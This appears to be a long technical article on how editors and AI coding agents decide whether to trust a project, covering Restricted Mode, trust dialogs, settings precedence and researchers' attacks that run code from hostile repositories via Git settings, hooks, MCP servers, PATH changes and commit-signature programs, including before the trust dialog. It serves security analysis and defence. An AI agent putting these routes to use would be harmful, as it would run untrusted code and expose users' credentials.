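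The bulletin lists 2021.2.4 as the fixed version for JetBrains, while Steven and Sonar list 2021.3.1, the release with Trusted Projects. The bulletin doesn't explain the difference, but JetBrains may have also fixed the older 2021.2 series.

GitHub decided not to fix the flaw in its Atom editor. The problem also affected other kinds of tools. Talos, Cisco's security research group, reported it in TruffleHog, a program that searches repositories for leaked passwords and keys. People often run such scanners on repositories they have not yet checked, so a scanner is particularly likely to be used on a hostile one.

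### What Git's own checks cover

Some vendors told Steven that Git should fix the problem, since running Git on an untrusted repository ought to be safe. The Git security team saw the settings as features and thought any new limits needed public discussion. Steven originally agreed that tools that ran Git without asking were at fault. Git has since added two protections, but neither prevents the basic attack with an archive.

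Git's safe.directory setting is part of a check on who owns a repository. GitHub's *Git security vulnerability announced* (2022) describes the attack that prompted the check, CVE-2022-24765. On a shared computer, one user could create a .git folder in a location such as the top of the C: drive on Windows. If another user then ran Git in a folder below it that wasn't inside any other repository, Git searched the parent folders, found the attacker's .git folder and applied its settings.

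By default, Git now refuses to read the config file of a repository that belongs to another user. According to Git's documentation, users can list exceptions in the safe.directory setting, such as a repository that a team deliberately shares. The check protects against other users on the same machine but does little against a repository in a stranger's zip file, because whoever unpacks an archive normally owns the resulting files.

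Git 2.38.0, released in October 2022, added the setting safe.bareRepository to deal with hidden bare repositories. If the user sets it to "explicit", Git works with a bare repository only when someone has specifically pointed Git to it. The default, "all", keeps the old behaviour.

grith's *A Git Config Key Ran Code in Seven Coding Agents* tested this setting in September 2026. grith sells a security product for coding agents, so it has an interest in finding other defences lacking, but the test is simple and easy to repeat. With "explicit" set, Git 2.43.0 refused to use a hidden bare repository. It still ran the attacker's command in an ordinary repository that arrived with a hostile .git/config. Clearing core.fsmonitor each time Git ran did stop the command.

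The table compares the three defences against each way of delivering the attack.

| How the hostile settings arrive | Ownership check | safe.bareRepository set to "explicit" | Clearing core.fsmonitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another user's .git folder on a shared machine | Blocks | Does not block | Blocks this setting only |
| Bare repository hidden in a clone | Does not block | Blocks | Blocks this setting only |
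| Ordinary repository unpacked from an archive | Normally does not block | Does not block | Blocks this setting only |

Git's developers have also decided to make "explicit" the default. In *safe.bareRepository*, an April 2026 patch, Schindelin (2026) proposed the change for Git 3.0, a natural point for changes that may break existing habits. Users who rely on the old behaviour can restore it. Git's tests are already written for the new default in builds that include the 3.0 changes, but Git's website still listed 2.56.0 as the latest release in mid-October 2026. The new default will protect people who have never heard of the setting, but only from hidden bare repositories.

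In a notice about another Git flaw, reproduced in Vulners' *RH:CVE-2024-32465*, Red Hat still advises users not to run Git in repositories from untrusted archives. That is hard to avoid when an editor or terminal runs Git for them.

### Four repairs that recur

Turning a feature off by default works best when few people need it. Vim could do this with expressions in modelines because ordinary modelines kept working. Some people's work depends on Git finding bare repositories automatically, so Git's maintainers made the protection optional in 2022. This avoided breaking anything but left most users exposed. A protection that users have to find and turn on, like the trust prompt in Visual Studio 2022, mainly helps people who already know about the danger.

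A list of safe values suits settings that are mostly plain data. In Emacs, the programmer who defines a variable can usually say which values are harmless. Git has many settings that can start programs, and Sonar thought it would be very hard to compile a reliable list of safe ones. In 2017, a contributor to Git's mailing list had warned that developers who tried to mark the unsafe options would probably miss some. Version 3.4.0 of the fish shell overrode only core.fsmonitor whenever it called Git, which stopped the known attack but did not change Git's other settings.

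Approving a file's exact contents works for files that are themselves programs, such as direnv's scripts. It works less well if a file changes often or calls other files. Git rewrites .git/config during normal work, for example when a user adds a server or starts tracking a new branch. If people had to approve the file after each change, they would soon agree without looking.

VS Code and the JetBrains editors ask users whether to trust a whole folder, so nobody has to list every dangerous setting. But every feature has to apply that decision, and one built-in extension was enough to defeat the protection in VS Code. Someone who only wants to see a project's history in the editor also has to enable everything else that trust allows. Sonar welcomed the VS Code fix but warned that repeated trust questions can lead to decision fatigue.

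All these fixes have to store the user's choices somewhere. Steven advised editor developers not to record trust inside the project, because an attacker who supplies the project could include the approval in it. Git likewise ignores safe.directory and safe.bareRepository settings in a repository's own config file.

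## Restricted Mode in Visual Studio Code

Before VS Code had one trust decision for a whole folder, each risky feature had its own warning. The extension for Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with runnable code, warned that opening certain visualisations could run JavaScript embedded in the file. The ESLint extension could run a project's code as soon as the folder loaded, and the warning about this was VS Code's first modal dialog, which blocked everything else until the user answered it.

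Whenever someone found another way for a project to run code, the Visual Studio Code team added another prompt. Dias, introducing Workspace Trust for Microsoft in July 2021, compared this approach to Whack-a-Mole. Users faced several slightly different questions, and no answer applied to the whole project. Version 1.57 introduced a single trust decision for each folder, which extensions can look up instead of asking again.

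Some extensions ask for their own permission to trust a folder, in addition to VS Code's. One is made by the security company Snyk and scans projects for vulnerable code. To find out which packages a project depends on, the scan starts programs such as pip and Maven, and a hostile configuration file could make those programs run other code.

The trust dialog, which many users came to dislike, was the team's second design. At first, VS Code opened new folders in Restricted Mode without asking, marked this with a small icon, and requested trust only when a feature needed it. In Microsoft's tests, people ignored the notification and rarely granted trust. They noticed that features had stopped working, assumed they had broken something, and spent the session trying to fix it. The team therefore decided to ask as soon as the user opened a folder. To make up for the interruption, the dialog also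 let people trust the parent folder, since most of the developers the team had talked to kept their code in one main place.

### What Restricted Mode withholds

In its roadmap at the time, Microsoft aimed to let users safely clone a repository and read its source code without unauthorised code running. Restricted Mode therefore still allows browsing and text editing but limits six other parts of the editor.

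The newest of these is AI agents, which do not run in an untrusted folder. Microsoft disables them because of the risk of prompt injection, since an agent may read any file in the project. Opening the project in VS Code's separate window for managing agent sessions doesn't get around the restriction, because that window shares the editor's trust state. Disabling agents should also stop their hooks, which run only during agent sessions. This matters more since *January 2026 (version 1.109)* (2026) announced that VS Code would read Claude Code's configuration files, including the hooks in a project's settings.

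Restricted Mode blocks the terminal because a shell can run code from the current folder before the user types anything, for example by loading a file of environment variables. If the user tries to open a terminal, VS Code prompts them to trust the folder first, and opens nothing if they cancel. Version 1.109 added a setting that allows the terminal while the folder stays restricted, for people who have configured their shells not to run such code automatically.

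VS Code treats tasks in much the same way, and asks for trust even if the user only wants to list them. Restricted Mode disables debugging because it starts a debugger program and a project can specify a task to run first. Dias gives the example of a project that runs a build before every debugging session, with an unrelated extra step hidden in the build.

Restricted Mode disables only some project settings. VS Code ignores the ones that could start a program, such as the location of a linter, and users can display the full list in the settings editor. For example, the PHP extension that comes with VS Code can check code for errors using a PHP program, whose location is specified in a setting. In an untrusted folder, the extension ignores the location in the project's settings.

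### How extensions declare their support

The last part is extensions, where VS Code has to rely on other people's knowledge of their own code. Each extension comes with a manifest, a file that describes it to the editor. The author can use it to declare one of three levels of support for Restricted Mode:

- With full support, the extension works as usual, because nothing it does requires trust.
- With no support, it stays off until the user trusts the folder.
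- With limited support, it runs, but its author has to turn off the risky features.

Declaring full support for Restricted Mode is sometimes right even for an extension that looks dangerous. VS Code's extension guide recommends it for most debuggers, because the editor already blocks debugging in that mode.

Limited support takes the most work. The author can list settings that should come only from the user, and VS Code then withholds the project's values from the extension without further code. For everything else, the extension has to check whether the user has trusted the folder. An extension that hides a command from the menus also has to refuse to run it, since the guide warns that something else may still call the command.

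If an extension's manifest doesn't mention trust, VS Code treats the extension as not supporting Restricted Mode and tells the user that some extensions are disabled. The guide calls this the most security-conscious choice. VS Code can't determine on its own whether an extension runs project code, and an author who never considered the question may well have written one that does. Colour themes and similar extensions are exempt because they contain no code to run.

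The rule also turns off harmless extensions that nobody maintains any more. Users can override the declaration for a particular extension and limit the override to one version. Limiting it seems wise, since an update could add a feature that runs project code. Microsoft advises caution with any override because the extension's author may have had a good reason for the restriction.

A declaration can also be wrong, as VS Code's own Git extension showed with CVE-2021-43891.

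### Which folders and files count as trusted

The editor's trust page normally has a button for withdrawing trust, but if a project inherits its trust from a parent folder, the page only shows a message that the trust comes from another folder. The user has to find that folder in the list of trusted folders and remove it from the list, or move the project out of the folder.

A VS Code window can hold several folders. When the user adds a new one to a trusted window, the editor prompts them to choose whether to trust its files. If they don't trust them, the whole window goes into Restricted Mode, including the folders they had already trusted.

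When someone opens a single file from outside the trusted folders, such as a log or a downloaded script, VS Code offers to open it in the current window or in a new, restricted one. A user who chooses the current window and has VS Code remember that choice for all workspaces won't be asked again.

By default, Visual Studio Code fully trusts a window with no folder open and runs all extensions in it. The risk is limited because there are no project files for an attacker to control, and opening a file brings up the prompt about loose files. Users can restrict an empty window, but the restriction ends when they restart it unless they change a setting.

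VS Code also trusts some environments automatically. Its documentation mentions GitHub Codespaces, which are cloud development machines run by GitHub, and Docker containers, which package a program with the files it needs. According to Microsoft, users should already trust these managed environments. That is a reason to trust whoever set up the environment, but not the author of the project inside it. A stranger's project may do less damage in a container than on the developer's own machine, but how much less depends on which files and credentials the container can reach.

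### The same project in two folders

Microsoft suggests keeping trusted and unfamiliar projects in separate folders. A developer could put familiar repositories in a folder called TrustedRepos and trust the whole folder, and put unfamiliar ones in ForEvaluation and decide whether to trust each one separately.

Suppose the developer with the take-home exercise clones it into both. The exercise contains a task set to run when the folder opens, its own copy of a linter, and a setting that points the PHP extension to a program inside the project. The developer has installed an extension for the linter whose author has not declared support for Restricted Mode.

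| | In TrustedRepos | In ForEvaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the project | No trust question | Restricted Mode, with a banner |
| PHP setting | The extension can run the project's program | The extension ignores the project's program |
| Linter extension | Runs, and may load the project's copy of the linter | Off |
| Automatic task | Runs if the developer has allowed automatic tasks | Does not run |
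| Terminal | Opens | Asks for trust first |
| AI agents | Available | Off |

If a developer clones the recruiter's exercise into TrustedRepos out of habit, VS Code treats it as trusted without showing a prompt. If they clone the same files into ForEvaluation, they can read the project before deciding whether to trust it, and pressing Trust adds only that project to VS Code's list of trusted folders.

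Members of the VS Code team work this way. Dias trusted a folder of repositories from Microsoft's GitHub organisation and put everything else in a second folder called "scratch". Daniel Imms, another team member, described a similar pair, named "dev" and "playground", in the discussion that Visual Studio Magazine reported.

Trusting a whole folder of projects only works if people choose the categories well and sort their projects carefully. One of the groupings in Microsoft's documentation has a folder for the user's own forks, which are personal copies of other people's repositories. Other people usually wrote most of the code in a fork, so trusting that folder would mean trusting everyone who wrote code in it.

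### What Restricted Mode cannot stop

The most important documented limit of Restricted Mode is that it can't stop a malicious extension, because the attacker who writes it can declare full support for untrusted workspaces. An extension that declares limited support has to check for trust in its own code, and a dishonest author can leave the check out.

Dias described Workspace Trust as "helping good extensions make good decisions". Microsoft planned other measures against bad extensions, such as verifying publishers and signing extensions. GitHub (2026) reported that VS Code now waits two hours before automatically installing a new version of an extension. This gives others some time to notice if an attacker has taken over a popular extension, but it won't help if the takeover goes unnoticed for much longer.

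Reading a project can mislead a developer even if nothing runs. Dias pointed out that attackers can use unusual Unicode characters to hide malicious code in text that looks normal. A developer could therefore inspect a project in Restricted Mode, find nothing wrong, and trust it.

Restricted Mode also applies only inside VS Code. If the developer opens the same folder in a separate terminal, the shell can run whatever the editor was blocking. Users can also turn the feature off, permanently in the settings or for one session when they start the editor from the command line. Microsoft recommends leaving it on.

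### Two changes of default in 2026

In January 2026, a Jamf Threat Labs report on fake recruiters' use of VS Code tasks set off a public argument over who was to blame. During the argument, Imms said the team planned to change the default for automatic tasks in version 1.109.

Version 1.109 of VS Code, released on February 4, changed the setting that allows automatic tasks from on to off, according to its release notes. As Imms had warned, trusting a malicious project is still unsafe. Even with automatic tasks off, the copy in TrustedRepos can start a program through the PHP setting or the linter.

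Some people in the same discussion wanted VS Code to open every new folder in Restricted Mode. Imms wrote that he "highly" doubted this would ever happen, since it would cause more confusion and be a big change for users. He preferred to do it only for a few locations, such as temporary folders and the user's home directory, but promised to pass on the point that people often open a folder just to make one edit or read a log.

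The larger change came about five months later, in version 1.126, released on June 24, 2026. This version opens new folders in Restricted Mode and shows only a banner. *Visual Studio Code 1.126* (2026) explains that the dialog had interrupted people before they could look at the folder's contents. Now they can browse the code first and trust it when they are ready. Microsoft made the change by switching the default for "security.workspace.trust.startupPrompt" from "once" to "never", the value Dias had been using on his own machine in 2021. Anyone who wants the dialog back can set it to "once".

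This is a clear improvement for someone who only wants to read a file. Previously, they had to say whether they trusted the project's authors before seeing any of its files, and a careless click gave the project full trust.

It is less clear what will happen when people need more than that. The new default is close to the design that failed Microsoft's tests before 2021, in which users thought the editor was broken. The result may be different now because the banner is easier to see than the earlier icons and many users have already encountered Restricted Mode, but the release notes mention no new tests. Someone who opened the folder to use an agent will also immediately find the agent switched off, and may press Trust before reading any files.

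The same release removed a button for trusting the parent folder. It stood next to the ordinary Trust button and looked just like it, so people could easily trust far more than they intended. They can still trust a parent folder by adding its path to the list. This reverses part of the 2021 design, which made trusting the parent easy so that people would see fewer dialogs. Neither change affects projects that inherit trust from a parent folder.

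### JetBrains, Theia and Zed

According to JetBrains' *Project security*, IntelliJ IDEA shows a dialog the first time the user opens a project, and one of the choices is to preview the project in Safe Mode. The editor often needs a build tool such as Gradle or Maven to determine how a Java project is organised, and this can involve running the project's build scripts. Safe Mode disables that step, along with startup tasks and database connections.

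JetBrains also leaves more to developers of plugins, its name for extensions. *Trusted Project*, JetBrains' guide for them, describes a check that a plugin can make in its own code to see whether the user has trusted the project, similar to limited support in VS Code. A developer who forgets the check could leave a risky feature running, whereas VS Code would turn off an extension whose developer had declared nothing.

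Theia IDE is an open-source editor that accepts VS Code extensions and largely follows VS Code's trust model. Its documentation, updated in May 2026, describes a dialog for new folders and a Restricted Mode that turns off AI features and stops MCP servers from starting automatically. Restricted Mode also ignores project settings that would change when an agent has to ask for confirmation.

Unlike VS Code, Theia loads extensions in Restricted Mode even if they don't declare whether they support untrusted workspaces. For now, it also treats limited support as full support. An extension that relies on the editor to withhold the project's values for certain settings may therefore receive them in Theia, even if its author followed VS Code's guide. Theia also lets users browse a project's version history in Restricted Mode. VS Code and JetBrains both turned off Git in untrusted projects after it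 let attackers run code, but whether this is a risk in Theia depends on how it calls Git. According to Theia's documentation, some parts of the editor may not respect Restricted Mode yet.

Zed, a newer code editor, had no such protection until December 2025. Opening a project could run commands from the project's own settings to start MCP servers and language servers (helper programs that analyse code for an editor). Swanson (2025) explains in *Zed Moves Toward Secure-by-Default* that Zed began to open everything in Restricted Mode after Aaron Portnoy of Mindgard reported this. A notice appears in the title bar, and a dialog opens only when the user clicks it. Zed adopted this default about six months before VS Code did.

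Zed's rules are stricter than VS Code's in some respects. Zed applies them to single files as well as folders, and ignores the project's entire settings file until the user grants trust. It also records trust separately for each machine, so trusting a folder on a laptop doesn't extend to the same path on a remote server. The first version did not cover downloads of debugging tools or the handling of Python environments, which Bulatov, Miller and colleagues, in *Introduce worktree trust mechanism (#44887)*, left as possible later additions. Like VS Code's in 2021, Zed's trust dialog included a checkbox to trust every project in the parent folder.

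## What accepting the trust dialog switches on in coding agents

People can still use an editor in restricted mode to read and edit a project without running any of it. A coding agent is less useful in an untrusted folder because its job usually includes running commands there. Vendors also have to decide how to handle project files that configure the agent itself, and their approaches differ a good deal. Gemini CLI and Cursor's editor don't ask about trust unless someone changes a setting.

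### What each agent loads before and after a yes

If the user doesn't trust a project, Codex still runs but ignores the project's .codex folders, which can hold settings, hooks and rules about which commands the agent may run. It loads the user's own settings and hooks as usual. OpenAI says that, depending on the setup, Codex may also start in read-only mode until the user trusts the folder.

Once the user accepts the trust dialog, Codex reads a settings file from every .codex folder between the top of the project and the folder where the user started it. If two files disagree, Codex follows the one nearer the starting folder, so someone who checks only the file at the top of a large project may miss the setting that applies. Codex records the decision by path in the user's own settings file. Teams with many repositories can also add a pattern there to trust everything under a work folder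 in advance, as Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*.

Gemini CLI shows the user more before they answer the trust dialog. It scans the folder and lists the custom commands, MCP servers, hooks and skills it finds, along with any project settings that would override the user's. It also flags settings that approve tools automatically or turn off the sandbox.

If the user declines, Gemini CLI continues in a safe mode. It ignores the project's settings and environment files and doesn't connect to any MCP server. It also asks before every tool use, even if the user has told it elsewhere not to. Some of these limits affect the user's own configuration, including custom commands they wrote for all their projects. Codex is more lenient. Gemini CLI's stricter approach makes some sense for an agent, because an untrusted project can still contain text meant to mislead the model into misusing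 tools the user has installed.

However, Google's documentation describes the trust feature as off by default, so people who don't know to turn it on see no dialog and get no safe mode. Microsoft also left the trust prompt in Visual Studio 2022 off by default.

In Claude Code, accepting the trust dialog activates the project's hooks and allow rules, most of the environment variables the project sets, and the plugin catalogues it names. Some less familiar settings can also start programs. For example, a project can name a script that fetches credentials for Anthropic's service or a cloud provider.

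Anthropic says that a project's MCP servers have their own approval prompt in Claude Code. But Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that in version 2.1, a project's settings could start a server with no prompt beyond the trust dialog. It reports that one click was also enough to start a server in Cursor, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot CLI.

Declining the trust dialog in Claude Code mostly means that the agent doesn't work in that folder. A background session starts only after the user accepts. If the user tries to move a running session into an untrusted folder and declines the dialog, the session stays where it was.

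Claude Code is also stricter than VS Code about trust that comes from a parent folder. If the job applicant clones the recruiter's exercise into a trusted work folder, Claude Code shows the dialog again because a nested Git repository doesn't inherit the folder's trust. An ordinary subfolder inherits only part of it. Claude Code shows no new dialog, but it doesn't apply the allow rules in the subfolder's shared settings file until the user trusts that exact folder.

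### Cursor's editor and command-line agent

Cursor is built on VS Code but ships with VS Code's Workspace Trust feature turned off, so it trusts every folder the user opens, without a prompt (Plaskett, 2026). Oasis Security drew attention to this default in 2025, and it had not changed when Alex Plaskett of the security company NCC Group examined Cursor in May 2026 for the white paper *An Introduction to AI Coding Agent Security*.

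Cursor's explanation is that restricted mode breaks the AI and other features that people use the product for. The company recommends opening repositories users don't trust in a basic text editor. This is reasonable advice for someone who already suspects a project, but the job applicant has no particular reason to suspect the exercise, and Cursor shows no prompt that might make them stop and think. Microsoft faced much the same trade-off and chose to disable agents in untrusted folders.

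Cursor does require the user to approve each connection to an MCP server and, by default, each use of the server's tools. But these approvals don't cover what the underlying editor can start, such as an extension that loads the project's own copy of a linter. Users can turn Workspace Trust on in their settings, and an organisation can enforce it on all its machines with device-management software.

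Cursor's command-line agent, a separate product with a different default, shows a trust prompt in each new folder. In a forum thread titled *--trust for interactive cursor-agent (or auto-trust new workspaces in CLI)*, a user who worked in many folders found this tiresome and asked for a way to skip it. Someone suggested trusting one parent folder, which would stop the prompt for every repository inside it, including any created later. The user was happy with that, though it carries the same risk as trusting a parent folder in VS Code.

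Plaskett found that security controls could vary widely between the graphical and command-line versions of the same product, so a company that allows "Cursor" has decided little about which trust controls will apply.

### Which settings win

Trust determines whether a project's settings count at all. If they do, they may still conflict with the user's own. The table gives each agent's order of precedence, based on Anthropic's *Settings files and precedence* and OpenAI's *Config basics*.

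| Rank | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settings managed by an organisation | Command-line options |
| 2 | Settings given on the command line | The selected profile, a named group of settings |
| 3 | The project's local file | Project files, nearest first |
| 4 | The project's shared file | The user's file |
| 5 | The user's file | The system's file |
| 6 | | Built-in defaults |

In both agents, a project's settings override the user's general settings. This is sensible for ordinary preferences, since a project may need a particular model or tool, and its authors know that better than a user writing global settings. But it also lets a stranger's file cancel a security precaution that the user meant to apply everywhere.

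A developer can disable all hooks in their user settings, but a project's settings can turn them back on. Anthropic notes this in its advice on headless runs and recommends disabling hooks on the command line instead, which overrides the project's settings.

Claude Code combines the permission rules from all its settings files, so a project can add allow rules to the user's but can't remove any. If any file forbids an action, no other file can allow it. A user who forbids the agent to read files containing passwords therefore keeps that protection in every project. However, the rule restricts only the agent's tools, so a program started by a hook could still read those files.

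Organisation-managed settings have the highest rank in Claude Code. An administrator can make them the only source of permission rules, in which case accepting the trust dialog no longer activates a project's allow rules. They can also disable the mode that skips permission checks. Claude Code accepts stricter values from lower levels for only a few settings. A project can stop the agent from reading files outside its working folder even if the organisation hasn't, and it can turn off remote control at startup but can't turn it on. This is a good way to treat files from an unknown author, because a hostile project can use such a setting only to cause inconvenience.

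Claude Code can run in the cloud on a fresh clone of a repository, and a cloud session with one repository reads the project's shared settings. The session also receives organisation policy delivered from Anthropic's administration console, but not from a policy file on the developer's laptop. A company that relies on laptop files could therefore have cloud sessions that follow the project's settings and none of the company's.

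### Local settings that came with the repository

Claude Code's settings.local.json file holds one user's preferences for one project. When the user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, Claude Code saves an allow rule there. It also configures Git to ignore the file, so the user doesn't commit it. Since the file normally belongs to the user, its allow rules can take effect before the user accepts the trust dialog.

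But anyone can create a file with that name. The recruiter could commit one to the exercise, and everyone who cloned the exercise would get it. If Claude Code relied on the name alone, the recruiter could put allow rules in the "local" file and avoid the trust step. The file would also take precedence over the team's shared settings.

Claude Code checks whether Git tracks the file. If it does, or if the settings folder is a link to another location, Claude Code treats the file as part of the repository and withholds its allow rules until the user trusts the folder. The check runs Git, which can start a program named in a hostile repository's configuration, so Claude Code doesn't run it until the user has trusted the folder or one above it. Until then, it withholds the local file's allow rules in almost every location, even if the user wrote them.

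Git tracking is a decent clue to a file's origin but doesn't prove who wrote it. A local settings file that arrives in an archive may be untracked or outside any repository, and Claude Code then treats it as the user's own. If the user unpacks the archive in a new location, they have at least answered the trust dialog first. If they unpack it inside a folder they already trust, and it isn't a Git repository, the file's allow rules can take effect without another prompt.

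### Settings a project can't change

Claude Code and Codex both ignore some project settings even after the user trusts the project. OpenAI lists nine that Codex ignores, with a warning at startup. These settings could redirect the user's credentials, change how Codex signs in to a model provider, or run notification and telemetry commands on the user's machine. The ones that redirect credentials would allow much the same attack as a flaw that let a project send Claude Code's traffic to another server, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.0.65.

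Claude Code doesn't let a project start the agent in auto mode or in the mode that skips permission checks. Before version 2.1.257, any settings file, including the project's, could turn off permission checks. Claude Code also ignores most attempts by a project to change where it exports telemetry.

These refusals look odd because the agents accept other settings that run the project's programs, and an attacker whose program is already running has little need for the forbidden settings. Codex rejects a notification command from a trusted project but will start an MCP server from the same file, although the project chooses both programs. Claude Code won't let a project turn off permission checks but will run the project's hooks, which never go through those checks.

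There is still a practical case for refusing project settings that redirect a contributor's credentials. Teams often have good reasons to share hooks and MCP servers, but a legitimate project seldom needs to redirect credentials. Blocking these settings barely inconveniences users and gives them one less thing to look for before accepting. It also helps if another safeguard confines the programs that the project starts.

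### How Codex added a second review for hooks

OpenAI tightened Codex's handling of hooks in three stages, which Datadog Security Labs traced through its releases:

- Version 0.122.0 stopped loading hooks and command rules from untrusted projects.
- Version 0.129.0 began to store a hash of each hook's exact definition and to skip the hook until the user had reviewed it.
- Version 0.131.0 added a review screen at startup.

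A person opening a project with hooks now decides whether to trust the project and then whether to trust each hook. OpenAI applies the same review to hooks that come with plugins, but not to hooks that an organisation manages.

The review still doesn't check the scripts a hook calls. This is a large gap in practice, because people tend to put anything longer than one command in a separate script. OpenAI's own example hook runs a Python script inside the project.

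The review also covers only hooks, but OpenAI lets a project define MCP servers in the same file. A user who has just examined a hook could easily assume that nothing else in the project starts automatically.

### Datadog's tests in August 2026

Datadog's researchers started from the hook review and asked whether a malicious repository could get the same result as a hook without declaring one. They published two ways to do this, one for Codex and one for Claude Code. Both work only after the user accepts the trust dialog.

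For Codex, Datadog Security Labs added a settings file that defined a local MCP server, which Codex would start by running a Python script from the repository. When they opened the trusted project, Codex read the file and started the script immediately, before the first prompt. The model didn't have to use any of the server's tools. A hook in the same project would have waited for a separate review. The lab's diagram of the tests, *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review*, gives the version as Codex CLI 0.143.0.

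A server definition can name a program and list which of Codex's own environment variables to pass to it. Developers often keep access tokens in environment variables, so a hostile definition could list the ones that contain tokens.

The researchers made Claude Code run a substitute for Git, as in the take-home exercise, by changing PATH in the project's settings. This worked because Claude Code ran Git by name rather than by its full path. The substitute was a small script in the repository that logged its process ID and current folder before starting the real Git.

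Anthropic could close this route by having Claude Code call Git by its full path, but the project's environment variables would still reach other programs, such as Bash, Node.js and Python.

The researchers demonstrated these routes on their own projects, which shows that the routes exist but not how often attackers use them. The results also depended on the versions tested. Codex has since been updated, and Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) dates version 0.169.0, which improved its trust safeguards, to November 13.

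Datadog suggests that companies wanting to detect such attacks watch for programs that an agent starts from inside a project, particularly before the first prompt. Normal Git and MCP activity can look similar, so a useful alert has to combine several clues, such as which program started another, from which folder and when. Datadog sells this kind of monitoring software, but its main recommendation, which doesn't require any, is to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment that contains no sensitive credentials.

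### What still limits the agent after a yes

Once the user trusts a project, the agent's permission model determines what the language model may do. Plaskett compared the permission models of Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and found that the three agents rely on permission prompts and sandboxes to different degrees.

Suppose the model tries to run the job applicant's failing tests. In the default mode that Plaskett describes, Claude Code checks the command against the rules that forbid it, then those that require asking the user, then those that allow it. If no rule allows the command, the user decides. Claude Code has no sandbox by default, so an approved command runs with the user's full rights. In auto mode, the classifier makes many of these decisions instead.

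On a Mac, Cursor's editor runs the agent's commands in a sandbox by default and doesn't ask for approval of actions inside the project. It asks when a command needs files outside the project or a network address that isn't on its list of allowed addresses. The project's tests would probably run without a prompt, but the sandbox would give malicious code in them less access to the rest of the machine.

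Codex has one setting for its sandbox and another for when the agent must ask for approval. For a folder under version control, OpenAI recommends letting the agent write inside the project and ask when it needs more access.

These differences matter much less for programs that the project itself starts, such as hooks, which Plaskett says typically run outside the sandbox. A company that chooses Cursor for its sandbox or Claude Code for its detailed rules could still have little protection from a malicious hook in a project the user has trusted.

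According to Plaskett, vendors treat code that runs before the user accepts the trust dialog as a vulnerability for them to fix, and a malicious script that starts afterward as the user's own risk. Even in a trusted project, they still accept reports about sandbox escapes, ways around permission prompts, and changes to protected configuration files.

NCC Group's July 2026 white paper has two limits as a comparison of trust models. It leaves out MCP servers, on the grounds that their risks are already well known, so it doesn't cover the route Datadog used in Codex. It also says that only the command-line versions of Claude Code and Cursor show a trust dialog at startup. This seems to conflict with Datadog's tests of Codex, which began with a decision to trust the project.

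### The agents compared

The table compares the agents on the six parts of a trust decision. The Claude Code column follows Anthropic's documentation, which covers features up to version 2.1.267. The Codex column combines OpenAI's documentation with Datadog's tests of version 0.143.0. The default settings in the Cursor column are those Plaskett recorded in May 2026. Google's documentation gives no version for Gemini CLI, and that column assumes the user has turned on the trust feature.

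| | Claude Code, up to 2.1.267 | Codex, 0.143.0 | Gemini CLI, trust turned on | Cursor editor, May 2026 | Cursor command-line agent, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The user | The user, sometimes in advance for many folders | A connected editor, otherwise the user | Nobody, unless someone turns trust on | The user |
| What they trust | A repository, without others nested in it | A location, plus each hook's exact definition | A folder or its parent | Every folder | A folder and everything in it |
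| Which rights they grant | Hooks, allow rules and most environment variables; MCP servers have a separate prompt | Project settings and MCP servers; hooks need a second review | Project settings, environment files, MCP servers and custom commands | All editor features; MCP servers need separate approval | Project hooks |
| What the tool shows | Allow rules and extra folders | Hook definitions, in the second review | Commands, MCP servers, hooks, skills, changed settings and warnings | No trust question | A trust prompt |
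| How long it lasts | Until revoked, or one session in the home folder | Until the user changes it; a hook's approval ends when its definition changes | Until the user changes it | No decision to expire | Carries over to repositories added later |
| If nobody answers | Waits, but a headless run goes ahead | Skips hooks that nobody has reviewed | A headless run stops with an error | Opens the folder as trusted | A headless run can skip the prompt with an option |

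## Code that runs before the trust dialog is answered

A trust dialog protects the user only from what a tool does after they answer it. Coding agents do a fair amount of work before showing it, and since 2025 researchers have repeatedly found ways for a project to run code during that time.

Pre-trust execution is an ordering flaw in which a project's hook runs before the user answers the trust dialog. The hook can do the same damage as one that runs after the user accepts, but the user has no chance to refuse it first, and refusing afterwards doesn't undo what it did.

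### The first seconds of a session

An agent with a trust dialog starts in roughly this order:

1. It reads settings files, which may include the project's.
2. It asks Git about the folder, such as the name of the current branch and which files have changed.
3. It looks for an earlier trust decision and, if it finds none, draws the dialog.
4. The user answers.
5. If the user accepts, it loads the project's hooks, MCP servers and allow rules.

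The details vary between agents and versions, but the early steps have ordinary purposes. The agent reads settings early because some of them, such as how to sign in, affect startup itself. *The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) says the agent runs Git commands to work out where it is and what has changed. *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026) adds that the agent puts the output of those commands into the model's standing instructions.

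Any of the first three steps is unsafe if it acts on something the project controls. The agent may start a program the project specifies, send data to an address the project supplies, or let a project file influence whether the dialog appears.

### Project code that starts too early

One early flaw in Claude Code involved Yarn, a JavaScript package manager that projects can extend with their own plugins. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025), a project's plugins could run code before the user accepted the trust dialog if the machine had Yarn 3.0 or later. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.39. A developer who reviewed only Claude Code's settings files would have missed the plugins, because they belonged to Yarn.

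Anthropic fixed a second flaw, CVE-2025-59536, in version 1.0.111. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025), attributes it to a bug in the trust dialog's implementation and gives few details. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, published more the following February in *Caught in the Hook*. Their report covers attacks through hooks, MCP servers and environment variables in a project's configuration files, which a user could receive just by cloning the repository.

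In a study for Sonar, Nizry logged the files Claude Code opened and the commands it ran before the trust dialog appeared. One command was `git status`, which runs whatever program the repository's `core.fsmonitor` setting names. Sonar had found the same problem in VS Code about four years earlier.

In version 2.0.34, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it no longer ran "git status" before the user accepted the trust dialog. Nizry found that version 2.0.50 still ran five other Git commands before that point, though none gave him an obvious way to run code. He first tried Git's setting for a pager, a program for scrolling through long output, but Git only starts a pager when its output goes to a terminal, and Claude Code was capturing the output. He also tried the settings for outside programs that compare files, but these failed because Claude Code was having Git list only the names of changed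 files.

The third idea worked. Commits can be signed to show who wrote them. A repository's settings can make Git check those signatures whenever it lists past commits, and can also name the program that does the checking. An attacker can therefore name their own program, and Git will run it. The attack required a repository with at least one signed commit, which Nizry got by copying a public project.

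The two attempts failed for reasons unrelated to security. One of them might have succeeded if Claude Code's developers had wanted the contents of the changes as well as the file names.

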